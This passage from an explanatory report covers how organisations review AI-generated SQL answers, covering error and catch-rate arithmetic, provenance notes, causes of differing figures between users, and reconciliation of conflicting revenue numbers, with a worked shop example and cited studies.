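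Without such a display, people seem to check very little. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in data analysis use ChatGPT to make charts from a table of films or cars. In 60 sessions, participants tried to verify the data only three times, and they questioned a chart mostly when it looked wrong. In 26 sessions they ended up with a useless or nearly useless chart, a false conclusion, or both, yet they rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5. Two participants got charts of film budgets and earnings over time that looked almost identical but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had used yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other.

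Knowing the subject isn't enough if people don't examine the work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so the agent tended to invent this information from the same facts it then used for the prediction. The resulting accuracy scores were high but meaningless. Afterwards, people with data science experience scored 51% on questions about what they had built, and the others scored 22%. But three of the eight experienced people scored zero. One had handed the whole job to several agents and had run out of time before looking at the result. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their work, but their work was no better.

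None of these studies measured how often employees without SQL notice a plausible wrong figure about their own company. They might do better than students, because a shop manager who sees takings every day could know at once that 500 is too high, or worse, because they have less time and can't read the query. Ipeirotis and Zheng say the main question their study leaves open is the broader one of whether users notice wrong queries that run without an error.

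An organisation can measure its own catch rate by mixing queries with known faults into the ordinary answers awaiting review, telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and counting how many they find. If they caught 18 of 30, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. The planted errors should include missing filters, duplicated rows and old tables, since reviewers may be good at finding one kind and poor at finding another.

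### How many errors get through

With a catch rate, the number of wrong answers that remain after checking is easy to estimate:

uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − s × c)

Here N is the number of questions, e is the error rate, s is the share of answers that someone checks, and c is the share of errors a checker catches. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, 5% of the answers are wrong, someone checks 20% of them at random, and the checker catches 60% of the errors:

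1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 44

Without checking, there would be 50 wrong answers. Checking 200 answers, or 20%, removes only six of them, leaving 44. Checking 40% leaves 38, and checking every answer leaves 20. Perfect checkers who looked at only 20% of answers would still leave 40.

The formula assumes that errors are no more common among the checked answers than among the rest. If people use a verifier or a hard-question label to choose doubtful answers to check, s should be the share of all errors that are in the checked answers. For example, if the 200 checked answers contained 30 of the 50 errors, 32 errors would get through. The formula also doesn't count correct answers that a checker wrongly changes.

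Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful, and they aren't. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions feed important decisions, where a mistake costs ten hours to put right, and a mistake in the other 800 costs ten minutes. The first group contains 10 errors and the second contains 40. Each policy below spends the same effort, except the first:

| Policy | Errors left in important answers | Errors left in other answers | Time lost to errors |
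|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 10 | 40 | 107 hours |
| Check 200 answers at random | 8.8 | 35.2 | 94 hours |
| Check the 200 important answers | 4 | 40 | 47 hours |

Random checking and checking by importance both leave 44 errors, but checking by importance halves the damage. Random samples are useful for estimating the error rate but are a poor way to prevent harm.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single answer. If a check takes time t and an uncaught error would cost L, the check is worthwhile when

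e × c × L > t

If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 60% of mistakes, a one-minute check is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about 33 minutes. A ten-minute check is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about five and a half hours. If the system has flagged an answer as doubtful and 20% of such answers are wrong, the threshold for a ten-minute check falls to just under an hour and a half.

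### Levels of review

These calculations suggest matching the check to the use of the figure:

| Use of the figure | Example from the shop | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual lookup | Roughly how many orders came in yesterday | Read the restated question, the dates and the source | The person asking |
| Decision within a team | How much stock to buy for October | Also compare with a dashboard and work out a few orders by hand | The person asking, with help from an analyst if the totals disagree |
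| Board paper or figure for leadership | September revenue after refunds | All six steps, with a written record | Someone who knows SQL and did not ask the question |
| Published accounts, tax or regulatory filings | Annual revenue | Take the figure from the accounting process, and use text-to-SQL only as a cross-check | Finance, under its normal controls |

The last row is strict because a single review leaves too much risk. At the rates above, a reviewed figure still has a 2% chance of being wrong (5% × 40%). If errors were independent, a paper with 20 such figures would have about a one in three chance of at least one error. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would cut that chance to about 15% at best, since two people reading the same query tend to miss the same things. For the figures that matter most, it is therefore better to reduce the error rate first, by using an agreed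 metric definition, and then review the result.

People also move figures from one level to another. Someone asks a casual question in Slack, and a colleague pastes the answer into a slide for the board. The figure then needs the check that suits its new use, but the colleague can only tell that this check is missing if the figure comes with some record of its origin.

### Provenance notes

Provenance is the record of which tables, definitions and query produced a figure, and how fresh the data was. At Anthropic, every answer from the company's data agent has a footer that names the kind of source (an agreed metric definition, a curated reference or a raw table), the age of the data and the owner of the table or model behind it. For the shop, a useful note might read:

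> Revenue after refunds for 1–30 September 2026 (UTC) was 250. This is paid orders minus all refunds on them, using the agreed definition `net_revenue`. The data is as of 6 October 2026, and the owner is finance.

A note like this covers much of the manager's share of the check. If the system had used the old copy of the orders table, the note would show `orders_sept` and a date of 30 September, giving a reader reason to ask about it. The note would not expose the faulty join behind the 350, because that query reads the right tables and current data. Anthropic does not claim that the footer makes answers more accurate. It treats a footer showing a raw table of unknown age as a signal to verify the figure before passing it to senior staff, but it has published nothing on how often people do so.

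Some experimental evidence suggests that notes affect what people believe. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that shows the steps behind a figure when the user hovers over it, such as filtering for mobile visitors and then calculating the share who reached the checkout. In the first experiment, 90 people rated ten correct statements about a shopping website on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with the program code, and 2.55 with the steps.

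People who saw the code believed the statements nearly as much as people who saw the steps. Yet they did not report understanding the system significantly better than people who saw neither, and over half of them were beginners at coding or had never done any. All the statements were true, but code that people can't follow probably makes a wrong figure more convincing too. That is a reason not to count showing the SQL as a safeguard for people who don't read SQL.

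In the second experiment, with 90 new participants, four of the ten statements were wrong, two of them because of a missing filter. People who saw the steps gave the wrong statements lower accuracy ratings than people who saw code or no explanation did. However, the display marked each wrong statement and the faulty step in red. The result shows that people heed a warning when a system has already found the error, but not that they would spot a missing filter in an unmarked note.

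Ordinary software should therefore write the note from the query that ran, for the same reason that SQLucid uses fixed rules. The note should also state exclusions ("cancelled orders excluded"), because readers are more likely to overlook a missing filter than to question a stated one.

### Sign-off for leadership figures

Anthropic's rule that a person must approve figures for leadership makes sense, because there are few of them and mistakes in them have serious consequences. But Anthropic has published no data on how many errors its approvers catch, and the studies above give reasons to doubt that approval alone achieves much. People's confidence in their checking was only weakly related to the checks they described, and experienced people who never looked closely at the AI's work understood none of it.

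A sign-off is more useful if the approver has to record what they found. For the shop's figure, the record would contain the restated question, the query, the count of rows and orders, the dashboard total, the slice they worked out by hand, and the date. An approver who had written "3 rows, 2 orders" would have been very unlikely to approve the 350. The record also lets the next person see which steps the approver skipped.

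The approver should be someone other than the person who asked the question, since that person already has a reading of it in mind and may want a particular answer. The approver should also have the authority to reject an answer and enough time to check it. If the request for approval arrives an hour before a board meeting, most people will probably read the SQL once and approve it.

### Whether review cancels the time saved

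Analysts who know SQL might as well write the queries themselves if they have to check every answer. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, the AI users saved about three and a half minutes per question, which would come to 58 hours over 1,000 questions. Checking each of those 1,000 answers for ten minutes would take 167 hours.

Checking only the 200 important answers would take 33 hours, which leaves 25 of the 58 hours saved. It would also prevent 60 hours of damage in the example above, while a random check of 200 answers would prevent only 13 hours, less than the time the check would take. These results depend heavily on the assumed hours, so an organisation should use its own figures. A team that rarely loses more than an hour to a mistake should do little beyond reading the note and glancing at a dashboard.

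The time saved is larger for people who can't write SQL, because they would otherwise wait for an analyst. OpenAI estimates that its own staff save two to four hours per query, and even if the true saving is a quarter of that, a ten-minute check is still worth the time. But the row counts still require someone who knows SQL, so some people will still have to wait for an analyst. Ipeirotis and Zheng suggest introducing such systems first to teams that can read the queries, and deciding separately about everyone else.

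Review also takes less time when a question comes up again. Once someone has checked the shop's query for revenue after refunds, they can save it as an approved query. In October the checker only has to confirm the dates, compare the total with the dashboard, and ask whether finance has changed the definition.

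## Why two users get different figures for the same question

Two people at the shop can each ask "What was revenue in September?", check the query carefully, and still get different figures without either of them making a mistake.

### Four answers for September

| Revenue | Rule | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Paid orders by UTC date, before refunds | 100 + 200 |
| 280 | The same orders, minus refunds made in September | 300 − 20 |
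| 250 | The same orders, minus all refunds on them so far | 300 − 20 − 30 |
| 450 | Paid orders by New York date, before refunds | 100 + 200 + 150 |

The last figure includes O4 because the customer placed that order at 02:00 UTC on 1 October, which was 22:00 on 30 September in New York.

All four rules are defensible. A manager comparing sales campaigns would probably want 300, and an accountant closing the books for September might want 280. Someone asking how much the shop kept from September's orders would want 250. If the staff and customers are all in New York, 450 matches their calendar. Combining New York dates with each of the two refund rules gives two more figures, 430 and 400.

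Most of these differences are about timing. September and October together come to 450 before refunds in either time zone, and 400 after refunds under either refund rule. Two people who get different figures for a month may therefore get much closer figures for the year.

Such choices also change the results of published research. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, describe an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country and then across countries, so one high-debt year in one country counted as much as a long run of them in another. The economies of high-debt countries appeared to shrink by 0.1% a year. With corrected data and equal weight for each year, they grew by 2.2%.

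Xu, Lin and Ma tested four models on 204 requests that each had two valid readings, such as counting rows or counting distinct people. The models could usually calculate either reading when the request spelled it out. When it didn't, they gave both readings in only 15% to 58% of the cases where they could calculate both, depending on the model. They mentioned that there was a choice in 38% to 70% of all cases.

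One question in the BIRD benchmark asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular bank. The reference query counts joined rows and returns 2,260, while counting each account once returns 55.

Two users get different figures for the same question when the model interprets the question differently or chooses a different table for one of them, or when the same query runs on different data. An ambiguous question isn't enough by itself, because a model that always picks the same interpretation gives everyone the same figure.

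### Chance

A language model writes a query one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If two ways of writing a revenue query are about equally likely, two users who type identical questions can get different queries.

Cui and Alexander (2026) measured how far this spreads through a whole analysis in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each model had to write Python code that combined 12 yearly files, marked reappointments, calculated the reappointment rate for each organisation and year, and tested whether that rate depended on the number of appointments. They tested each model with two ways of giving instructions and four levels of randomness, and ran each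 of the 48 configurations ten times.

Runs with identical settings often gave different results. The code nearly always produced files in the right format, but it differed in how it sorted records, broke ties and treated records with no organisation. These early differences affected the final results. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no significant relationship, but the estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign, and a few runs would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

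This was one loosely worded task, and the models wrote Python in a single pass, so the results don't show how often text-to-SQL users would get different figures. Human analysts also reach different results on tasks like this. Cui and Alexander cite a project in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine didn't.

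In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues at the software company GigaSpaces had GPT-4.1 write SQL for each question 100 times and marked every answer right or wrong. For each question, they took the larger group, right or wrong, as a share of the 100 runs. That share averaged 95% on 83 finance questions from BIRD, 84% on one customer's data and 94% on another's.

If a share p of the runs on a question get the same mark, two random runs get the same mark with probability

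p² + (1 − p)²

At 84%, this is about 73%, so on the less stable customer dataset, two users asking the same question would get one right and one wrong answer up to 27% of the time.

Chance is less likely to change how the model reads the question. Xu, Lin and Ma had each model write five queries for each of 55 requests that could be read two ways, and no model produced both readings for more than 14 of them. If one colleague consistently gets 300 and another consistently gets 250, chance is probably not the reason.

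To check whether the figures differ by chance, one person can ask the identical question several times, each in a new conversation. Ten matching answers make chance a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, because a figure that comes up one time in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten tries.

### Setting the randomness to zero

The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a less likely token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one, so in theory the same question always produces the same query.

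A language model often writes different SQL for the same question, even when it always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the query.

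In one of the lab's tests, 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, according to *GYROval* (2026). When the lab changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were identical. An organisation that runs its own model can make this change, but one that uses a provider's service usually can't. Some models no longer let users set the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

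Setting the temperature to zero also hides ambiguity. Suppose revenue is 300 before refunds and 250 after, and a model favours the first reading of a question 60 to 40. With ordinary sampling, about four users in ten get 250. At zero temperature, nearly everyone gets 300, including those who meant revenue after refunds.

Saving the SQL and rerunning it is a more reliable way to answer a repeated question consistently. According to Xu and colleagues at OpenAI, staff can turn a recurring analysis, such as a weekly business report, into reusable instructions for the company's in-house agent, so that different people's reports follow the same steps. The model presumably still writes the query, so some variation remains.

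The remaining causes change what the model reads or the data the query runs on. They can produce different figures even if the model is perfectly repeatable, and changing the temperature setting can't remove them.

### Different wording

Two users may word the same question differently, such as "revenue in September" and "How much did we make last month?", and the model may write a different query for each. In an example from *SPENCE* (2026), a model received several rewordings of a BIRD question about the monthly average number of schools that opened in Alameda County in 1980. One of its queries counted distinct school names, another counted school codes and divided by 12, and a third averaged the opening dates, which makes no sense.

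Tu, Wang and colleagues at Oracle (2026) tested rewording systematically in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*. They took 200 questions from Spider and 135 harder ones from Spider 2.0-Lite, and changed each in nine or ten ways. Some changes added noise, such as typing errors, random capitals and stray spaces. Others altered the tense or word endings, translated the question into Chinese, or translated it into Chinese and back. One question about years in which the main causes of traffic accidents were "different from those in other years" came back as "different from other years", which most people would read the same way.

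Five models answered the questions, and the researchers averaged five runs because the output varied even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On the easier questions, where the models wrote the query in one go, typing errors and the two kinds of translation reduced accuracy most. On the harder ones, where an agent explored the database, stray spaces and capitals made little difference, but translation and altered word endings reduced accuracy more, so agents apparently tolerate typos better than changes in wording.

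The test probably understates how much wording matters for two users, because it measured accuracy and not agreement. If accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, at least 5% of the answers have changed, but the share could be much larger, since some rewordings turn a wrong answer into a right one. The rewordings also didn't replace one business term with another, such as "sales" with "revenue", which seems the most likely source of trouble in a company. But some rewordings were unnatural or altered the meaning, such as one that put a question about past accidents into the future tense.

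One person can test whether wording is the cause by asking both versions of the question from the same account. If the figure changes with the wording, adding the missing details ("before refunds, by UTC date") to both versions should make the figures match.

### Similar tables

Two agents may also use different tables. Anthropic describes a data warehouse in which "revenue" could match forty datasets. At the shop, one user's agent might read `orders` and return 300, while another's reads the old copy `orders_sept` and returns 360.

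Even when the tables hold the same facts, their layout can change the answer. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, generated data for a social media platform and stored it in ten databases with different layouts. One layout kept all accounts in a single table with a column for the type of account, for example, while another had a separate table for each type. Four models answered the same 15 questions on every layout. The researchers then compared the layouts in pairs:

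agreement = questions with the same result on both layouts / 15

They repeated the test with a retail database. The average agreement was:

| Models from | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 82% | 89% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 68% | 82% |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 44% | 69% |
| DeepSeek | 34% | 47% |

The retail test used clearer questions and some newer models, which probably explains the higher scores. When the researchers also gave the models a full description of the retail data and its layout, the answers still differed in about 10% of the comparisons.

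One question was how many clips came from each live stream. In one database layout, the table that linked clips to streams listed only streams with at least one clip, so Claude's query left out the rest. In another, Claude used a `LEFT JOIN` and reported zero for streams without clips. In a third, streams shared a table with other live content, and Claude did not filter by type, so its result had about 2,000 extra rows. All three queries ran without error messages.

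The study doesn't show how often two agents in one company would pick different tables, because each model saw only one layout at a time. Some of the disagreement is also due to chance. DeepSeek, for example, wrote a correct query for one layout and a wrong one for another, although the relevant tables were identical in both. But Kanchinadam and colleagues also removed one source of disagreement by telling the models to return only ID numbers for the social media questions, because otherwise the columns differed too much to compare.

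This cause is easy to spot if each answer comes with a provenance note, because the two notes will name different tables.

### Earlier conversation and saved memory

An agent that keeps the conversation history will apply earlier instructions to later questions. A user who tells the shop's agent to use New York time and later asks for September revenue may get 450, while a colleague who asks in a new conversation gets 300.

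OpenAI's agent offers to save a user's corrections for next time, either for that user or for everyone. If one user saved "revenue means after refunds" as a personal memory, that user would get 250 while colleagues still got 300. Saving it for everyone would keep the figures the same, but if the correction were wrong, the whole company would get the wrong figure. Business rules therefore seem better suited to shared memory, after someone has reviewed them, and preferences such as chart format to personal memory.

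To test whether earlier messages or personal memory explain the difference, both users can ask the question in a new conversation, with personal memory off if the product allows it. OpenAI lets users view and edit saved memories, so its users can also look for one that affects the figure.

### Different apps with different guidance

Employees may ask the same agent from Slack, a code editor or a dashboard tool. If each app has its own copy of the company's guidance, some copies can be out of date. Suppose the shop's finance team changes the definition of revenue to subtract refunds, and Slack's copy is updated but the code editor's is not. The same question then returns 250 in Slack and 300 in the editor.

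Anthropic considers it essential that the same guidance produces the same answer everywhere. When someone changes the master copy of the guidance, the system automatically updates the versions that code editors and hosted apps use. Other apps read the guidance directly from a server, and the company's Slack agent rereads the files at the start of every conversation. Peng and Zhao warn that an agent with an outdated copy will keep giving the old wrong answer "with full confidence".

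The most reliable test is to change a guidance file and time how long each app takes to start using the new version. Peng and Zhao recommend doing this before launch. If the system logs the file version used for each answer, as Anthropic's Slack agent does, anyone investigating two conflicting figures can compare the versions. Apps may also run different language models, so the log should include the model's name.

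### Data that changed between questions

Someone who asked on 1 October for the shop's September revenue after refunds would have got 280. A colleague who asked on 6 October would have got 250 with the same definition and the same SQL, because a customer received another refund on 5 October.

The figure 280 is also correct for anyone who subtracts only the refunds made in September, so the number alone isn't enough to tell whether two people used different rules or asked on different days. A note with the date of the data can settle this, and so can running both queries again at the same moment. If the results now match, the data had changed between the original two runs.

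Late changes like these are normal in business records, since customers return goods and banks reverse payments weeks after a sale. Figures for recent months usually change more than figures for older ones. Two dashboards can also disagree for a few hours because one refreshes at midnight and the other at six.

### Personal and shared access rights

Many databases use row-level security to restrict which rows a person can see. Suppose the manager of one of the shop's branches can see only that branch's orders, and O2 came from another branch. The manager's query for September revenue returns 100, while the owner gets 300 from the same SQL.

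OpenAI's in-house agent queries the warehouse with the access rights of the person who asked, so it can give two people different totals by design. When someone lacks access to a table, the agent either says so or uses another dataset they can read. Using another dataset lets the agent still give an answer, but it can change the figure for a reason unrelated to the question. At the shop, an employee who can read `orders_sept` but not `orders` might get 360. The agent shows its assumptions and links to the results, so a careful user can discover the substitution, but the answer should state it plainly.

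Anthropic's Slack agent queries the warehouse through one shared account, whoever is asking. Everyone who can use the agent in a channel gets answers from the same data, so permissions can't cause two colleagues' figures to differ. Peng and Zhao explain that the company didn't want every Slack user to need their own warehouse login. A shared account isn't the only option in Slack, since OpenAI's agent also works there and uses each person's own permissions.

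The shared account raises a privacy problem. Anything it can read, anyone in the channel can ask about. Anthropic limits the risk in several ways:

- The account can read only checked and approved tables, and not raw event data or people's private work areas.
- Claude scans new columns for personal information and a person confirms the label. The warehouse then hides those columns from the account, along with any columns derived from them.
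- Only the data team can add the agent to a channel, because doing so gives every member access to the same data.
- Each query records the conversation and, where Slack provides it, the name of the person who asked. This helps with audits afterwards but doesn't block anything.

These measures deal mainly with personal details. A channel member could still ask about sales figures that the company has shown only to a few managers, unless the data team has kept the tables containing them out of the shared account. Totals can also reveal information about individuals, for example when a sales team has only one member.

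Shared access seems best for figures that everyone in the company may see, and personal access for salaries, customer records and results that branches should not see from each other. With personal access, each answer should state its scope, such as "orders from the New York branch only". To test whether permissions explain a conflict, both users can run the same saved SQL at the same time. If the results still differ, the cause is the difference in what each person can see.

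### When everyone gets the same wrong figure

Removing all these differences would make the system consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and ten users ask the same question. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten get the right answer would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In that case at least one of the ten would have a wrong figure about 40% of the time. If the errors are systematic, the system either answers a question correctly for everyone or makes the same mistake for everyone. For 100 questions, each asked by ten users, the two cases look like this:

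| | Independent errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Questions that all ten users get right | 60 | 95 |
| Questions on which users disagree | 40 | 0 |
| Questions that all ten users get wrong | almost none | 5 |

For the same number of wrong answers, users would notice independent errors far more often than systematic ones, because colleagues who compare their figures and find a conflict know that something needs checking. When the errors are systematic, ten people bring the same wrong number to a meeting and take the match as confirmation. For the same reason, agreement among repeated queries is only a weak sign that a query is right.

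Real systems make both kinds of error, but the systematic kind can be very common. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 software bugs. On 19 of them, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed the tests. Those bugs accounted for 68% of its failed attempts. The failed fixes for a given bug resembled one another, so the model seems to have repeated a misunderstanding. The tasks involved repairing code, not writing SQL, and GPT-5 is an older model, but the shop's missing status filter is the same kind of mistake.

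An agreed definition, a shared memory or a saved query removes differences between users' answers whether or not it is correct. Anything that makes answers more uniform therefore needs more checking at its source.

A system can also give users consistent answers by showing every valid reading of a question instead of choosing one. Two people at the shop who both see "300 before refunds, 250 after" have little reason to disagree. Xu, Lin and Ma built a method that first decides whether a request is ambiguous, then answers each reading in a separate call to the model. Compared with giving a single answer, the method raised the share of ambiguous requests for which users saw every valid reading by 29 to 63 percentage points, without making answers to clear requests less accurate. In simulated conversations, it also needed 35 to 41 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking a clarifying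 question.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose ten people ask the shop's system for September revenue. Six get 300, three get 250 and one gets 450. Several measures can describe how much these answers agree.

The simplest is the share of people with the most common answer, which here is 60%. The second is the chance that two people picked at random have the same figure. If n people ask and n_k of them get figure k, this is

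agreement = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

which gives (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 36/90, or 40%. Pairwise agreement is closer to what people experience when they compare notes. A stricter measure is the total agreement rate, the share of questions on which every run gives the same answer. This question would count as a failure. *PromptResponse* (2026) credits the measure to Atil and colleagues, who calculated it both for the model's raw text and for the final answer. For text-to-SQL, the final answer matters more, because two different queries can return the same number.

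None of these measures uses the correct answer. If finance's definition of revenue gives 250, only three of the ten people have the right figure, even though 60% agree on 300.

Some published measures compare right and wrong marks instead of figures. In Anavi and colleagues' study, a question that the model gets wrong in all 100 runs counts as 100% consistent, even if it returns a different wrong number every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a related formula. If a system gets a question right in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that question is

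(2p − 1)²

A question that the system gets right in nine of ten runs scores 0.64, one that it gets right half the time scores 0, and one that it always gets wrong scores 1. Tests of 15 models using this and other measures found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years. The formula is useful for comparing systems, but how often two figures match is more informative for an organisation whose employees get different numbers.

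An organisation can use the questions from its private test to measure what causes the differences. First, one account sets a baseline by asking each question five times with the same wording, in the same app and on the same snapshot of the data. The organisation then changes one thing at a time: the wording, the app, the account or the saved memory. Comparing each new run with each baseline run shows how much that change matters. If baseline runs agree with each other 92% of the time but with the reworded runs only 80% of the time, wording accounts for about 12 points of disagreement.

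Running 60 questions five times each takes 300 runs per condition. The larger agent in the LuthorSQL test cost about 2 cents a question, and at that rate each condition would cost about $6 in model fees. Five runs per question are enough for an average over all 60 questions, but not for a reliable figure on any one of them. In Anavi and colleagues' data, only 21% of questions reached a stable level of consistency within the first ten runs.

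Comparisons of users' results need the same rules for rounding and extra columns as the accuracy test, or harmless differences in format will look like disagreement. Recording accuracy next to agreement for each question also helps. Low agreement points to an unclear question or missing guidance, and the different figures often show which rule is in dispute. High agreement with low accuracy points to a mistake that the system repeats for everyone, which comparing users' answers would not reveal.

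## Settling a conflict between figures and assigning responsibility

Suppose one manager at the shop has a September revenue figure of 450 and another has 280. Someone has to find out why they differ, and someone has to decide which figure the shop will use. Until then, the managers can't sensibly plan October's stock.

### The cost of a wrong or disputed figure

Published cases involving text-to-SQL are scarce, probably because companies have little reason to announce that they acted on a wrong internal figure. Salesforce's *Agentic Transformation Pitfall* describes the clearest one. While preparing a quarterly review, the company's marketers asked Slackbot, an AI assistant in Slack, how many "marketing qualified leads" (promising potential customers) they had generated. One answer was 50,000 and another was 75,000, while the official dashboard showed 100,000. Salesforce altered these numbers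 to protect confidential data, so the real gaps may differ.

Both answers came from the live sales system. One query counted leads created in the quarter that had a campaign ID, and the other used a date field, but the official definition uses neither. The dashboard reads a snapshot from the end of the quarter, while the live count for a closed quarter keeps changing as leads gain and lose their qualified status.

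Salesforce gave Slackbot written instructions and connected it to the dashboard's definitions and data. The company reports that the answers now match every time but doesn't say how often it tested them. Salesforce sells both Slack and Tableau, the dashboard software, so the article is partly an advertisement. The article doesn't mention any decisions based on the wrong count.

A wrong figure can also survive several rounds of revision. *Hallucinations in AI Analytics*, a post by a data visualisation specialist, describes a dashboard about workers and retirees that a colleague built with Claude Code. The dashboard gave the wrong number for the "peak worker surplus" in 2008, which should have been 2.4 million. The page stored the number as fixed text, so each new version repeated it. Four professionals discussed the dashboard on their online show without noticing the mistake, which came to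 light only when someone asked afterwards whether the numbers were right. While writing the post, the specialist saw that the surplus had actually peaked in 2001, at 5.1 million.

The same thing can happen when someone pastes a database figure into a document that a data agent later reads. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both search company documents and discussions. If a manager writes 450 in a planning document, an agent later asked about October's fall in revenue could find it and use it as the September total. The 450 would then seem to have two sources. Neither company reports a case like this. Linking to the saved query instead of pasting the number would reduce the risk, because the agent could rerun the query.

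Surveys suggest that AI errors often reach clients and boards. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that more than six in ten financial services professionals believe AI errors have gone out in client work. The headline overstates this result, which measures what individuals believe rather than how many firms sent errors. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or outsiders. Both surveys cover AI errors in general, so they can't show how many came from database queries. Firms that sell checking tools or advice often commission surveys like these, which is another reason to treat the percentages as rough.

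Published accounts show no sign of a rise in errors. Hood (2026), in *Financial restatements drop 18%*, cites a count by Ideagen Audit Analytics showing that companies corrected their published accounts almost a fifth less often in 2025 than in 2024, continuing a long decline. But published accounts go through controls that an answer in Slack doesn't, and some errors from 2025 may not have surfaced yet. The count also doesn't include bad decisions based on internal figures.

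Errors in public documents are easier to find than errors in internal figures, such as a regional sales total that perhaps five people will ever see. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) reports that the consultancy withdrew a public report on the benefits of AI that appeared to contain many invented details.

The hours lost to conflicting figures are easier to estimate than to document. If two managers and an analyst each spend an hour on a conflict twice a week, they lose about 300 hours a year between them. Staff may also lose trust in the figures. Once they have seen 450 and 280 for the same month, they can't easily tell which other figures have the same problem, and some will probably go back to their own spreadsheets.

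### What chatbots add to an old problem

Organisations had conflicting figures long before chatbots. Two analysts could build dashboards with a "Revenue" column, one showing revenue before refunds and the other after. Anthropic writes that earlier attempts at self-service tended to produce either overlapping tables with inconsistent definitions or a growing number of metrics and dashboards as teams worked separately.

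Large banks are the best-documented example. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, concluded after the financial crisis that many banks couldn't add up their risks quickly and accurately. In 2013 it published principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239, and gave the largest banks until 2016 to meet them. According to the committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), only two of the 31 banks that supervisors assessed in 2022 complied fully. Several still lacked a common set of terms or a complete record of where their data came from. On some principles, the average rating was worse than in 2019. The committee blames old and fragmented systems, underfunded programmes and a lack of attention from boards.

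One way chatbots make the problem worse is that more people ask questions. Twenty people who ask about the same metric form 190 pairs. If each pair has a 10% chance of getting different figures, 19 pairs will conflict on average. In one of Anthropic's Slack channels for data questions, the agent answered more than 75% of the questions people posted over a month, according to Peng and Zhao.

The answers are also harder to compare, because people who ask a chatbot privately see only their own answers, while everyone who opens a dashboard sees the same page. And no analyst handles the question before it reaches the database. An analyst might have asked the shop's managers whether they wanted refunds subtracted, or noticed that two requests for "revenue" meant different things.

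However, a chatbot can save every query it runs, which few people do with their spreadsheets. Peng and Zhao also recommend keeping the agent in shared channels instead of private messages, so that colleagues can join in and others can review the thread later. This restores some of what a shared dashboard provides.

### Reconciling 450 and 280

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) defines reconciliation as "comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences". Two database figures can be reconciled as follows.

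**1. Retrieve both queries.** They should come from the log or the original conversations. Asking the questions again might produce different SQL. The first manager's query was:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
  AND ordered_at >= '2026-09-01 04:00'
  AND ordered_at <  '2026-10-01 04:00';
```

The times look odd because New York is four hours behind UTC in September, so midnight there is 04:00 UTC. The second manager's query was:

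```sql
SELECT
  (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
   WHERE status = 'paid'
     AND ordered_at >= '2026-09-01'
     AND ordered_at <  '2026-10-01')
  -
  (SELECT COALESCE(SUM(amount), 0) FROM refunds
   WHERE refunded_on >= '2026-09-01'
     AND refunded_on <  '2026-10-01')
  AS revenue;
```

**2. Run both on the same data.** One account should run both queries on a single snapshot. Here they again return 450 and 280, so neither changing data nor different access rights explains the gap. If a result had changed, the checker would have to rerun that query on the snapshot with its original user's permissions to tell whether the data or the access rights caused the change.

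**3. Compare the queries part by part.** The checker changes one thing at a time in the first query until it matches the second, and notes how far the total moves:

| What to compare | First query | Second query | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | `orders` | `orders` and `refunds` | None until the query subtracts refunds |
| Filters | Paid orders | Paid orders | 0 |
| Dates | September in New York | September in UTC | 150 |
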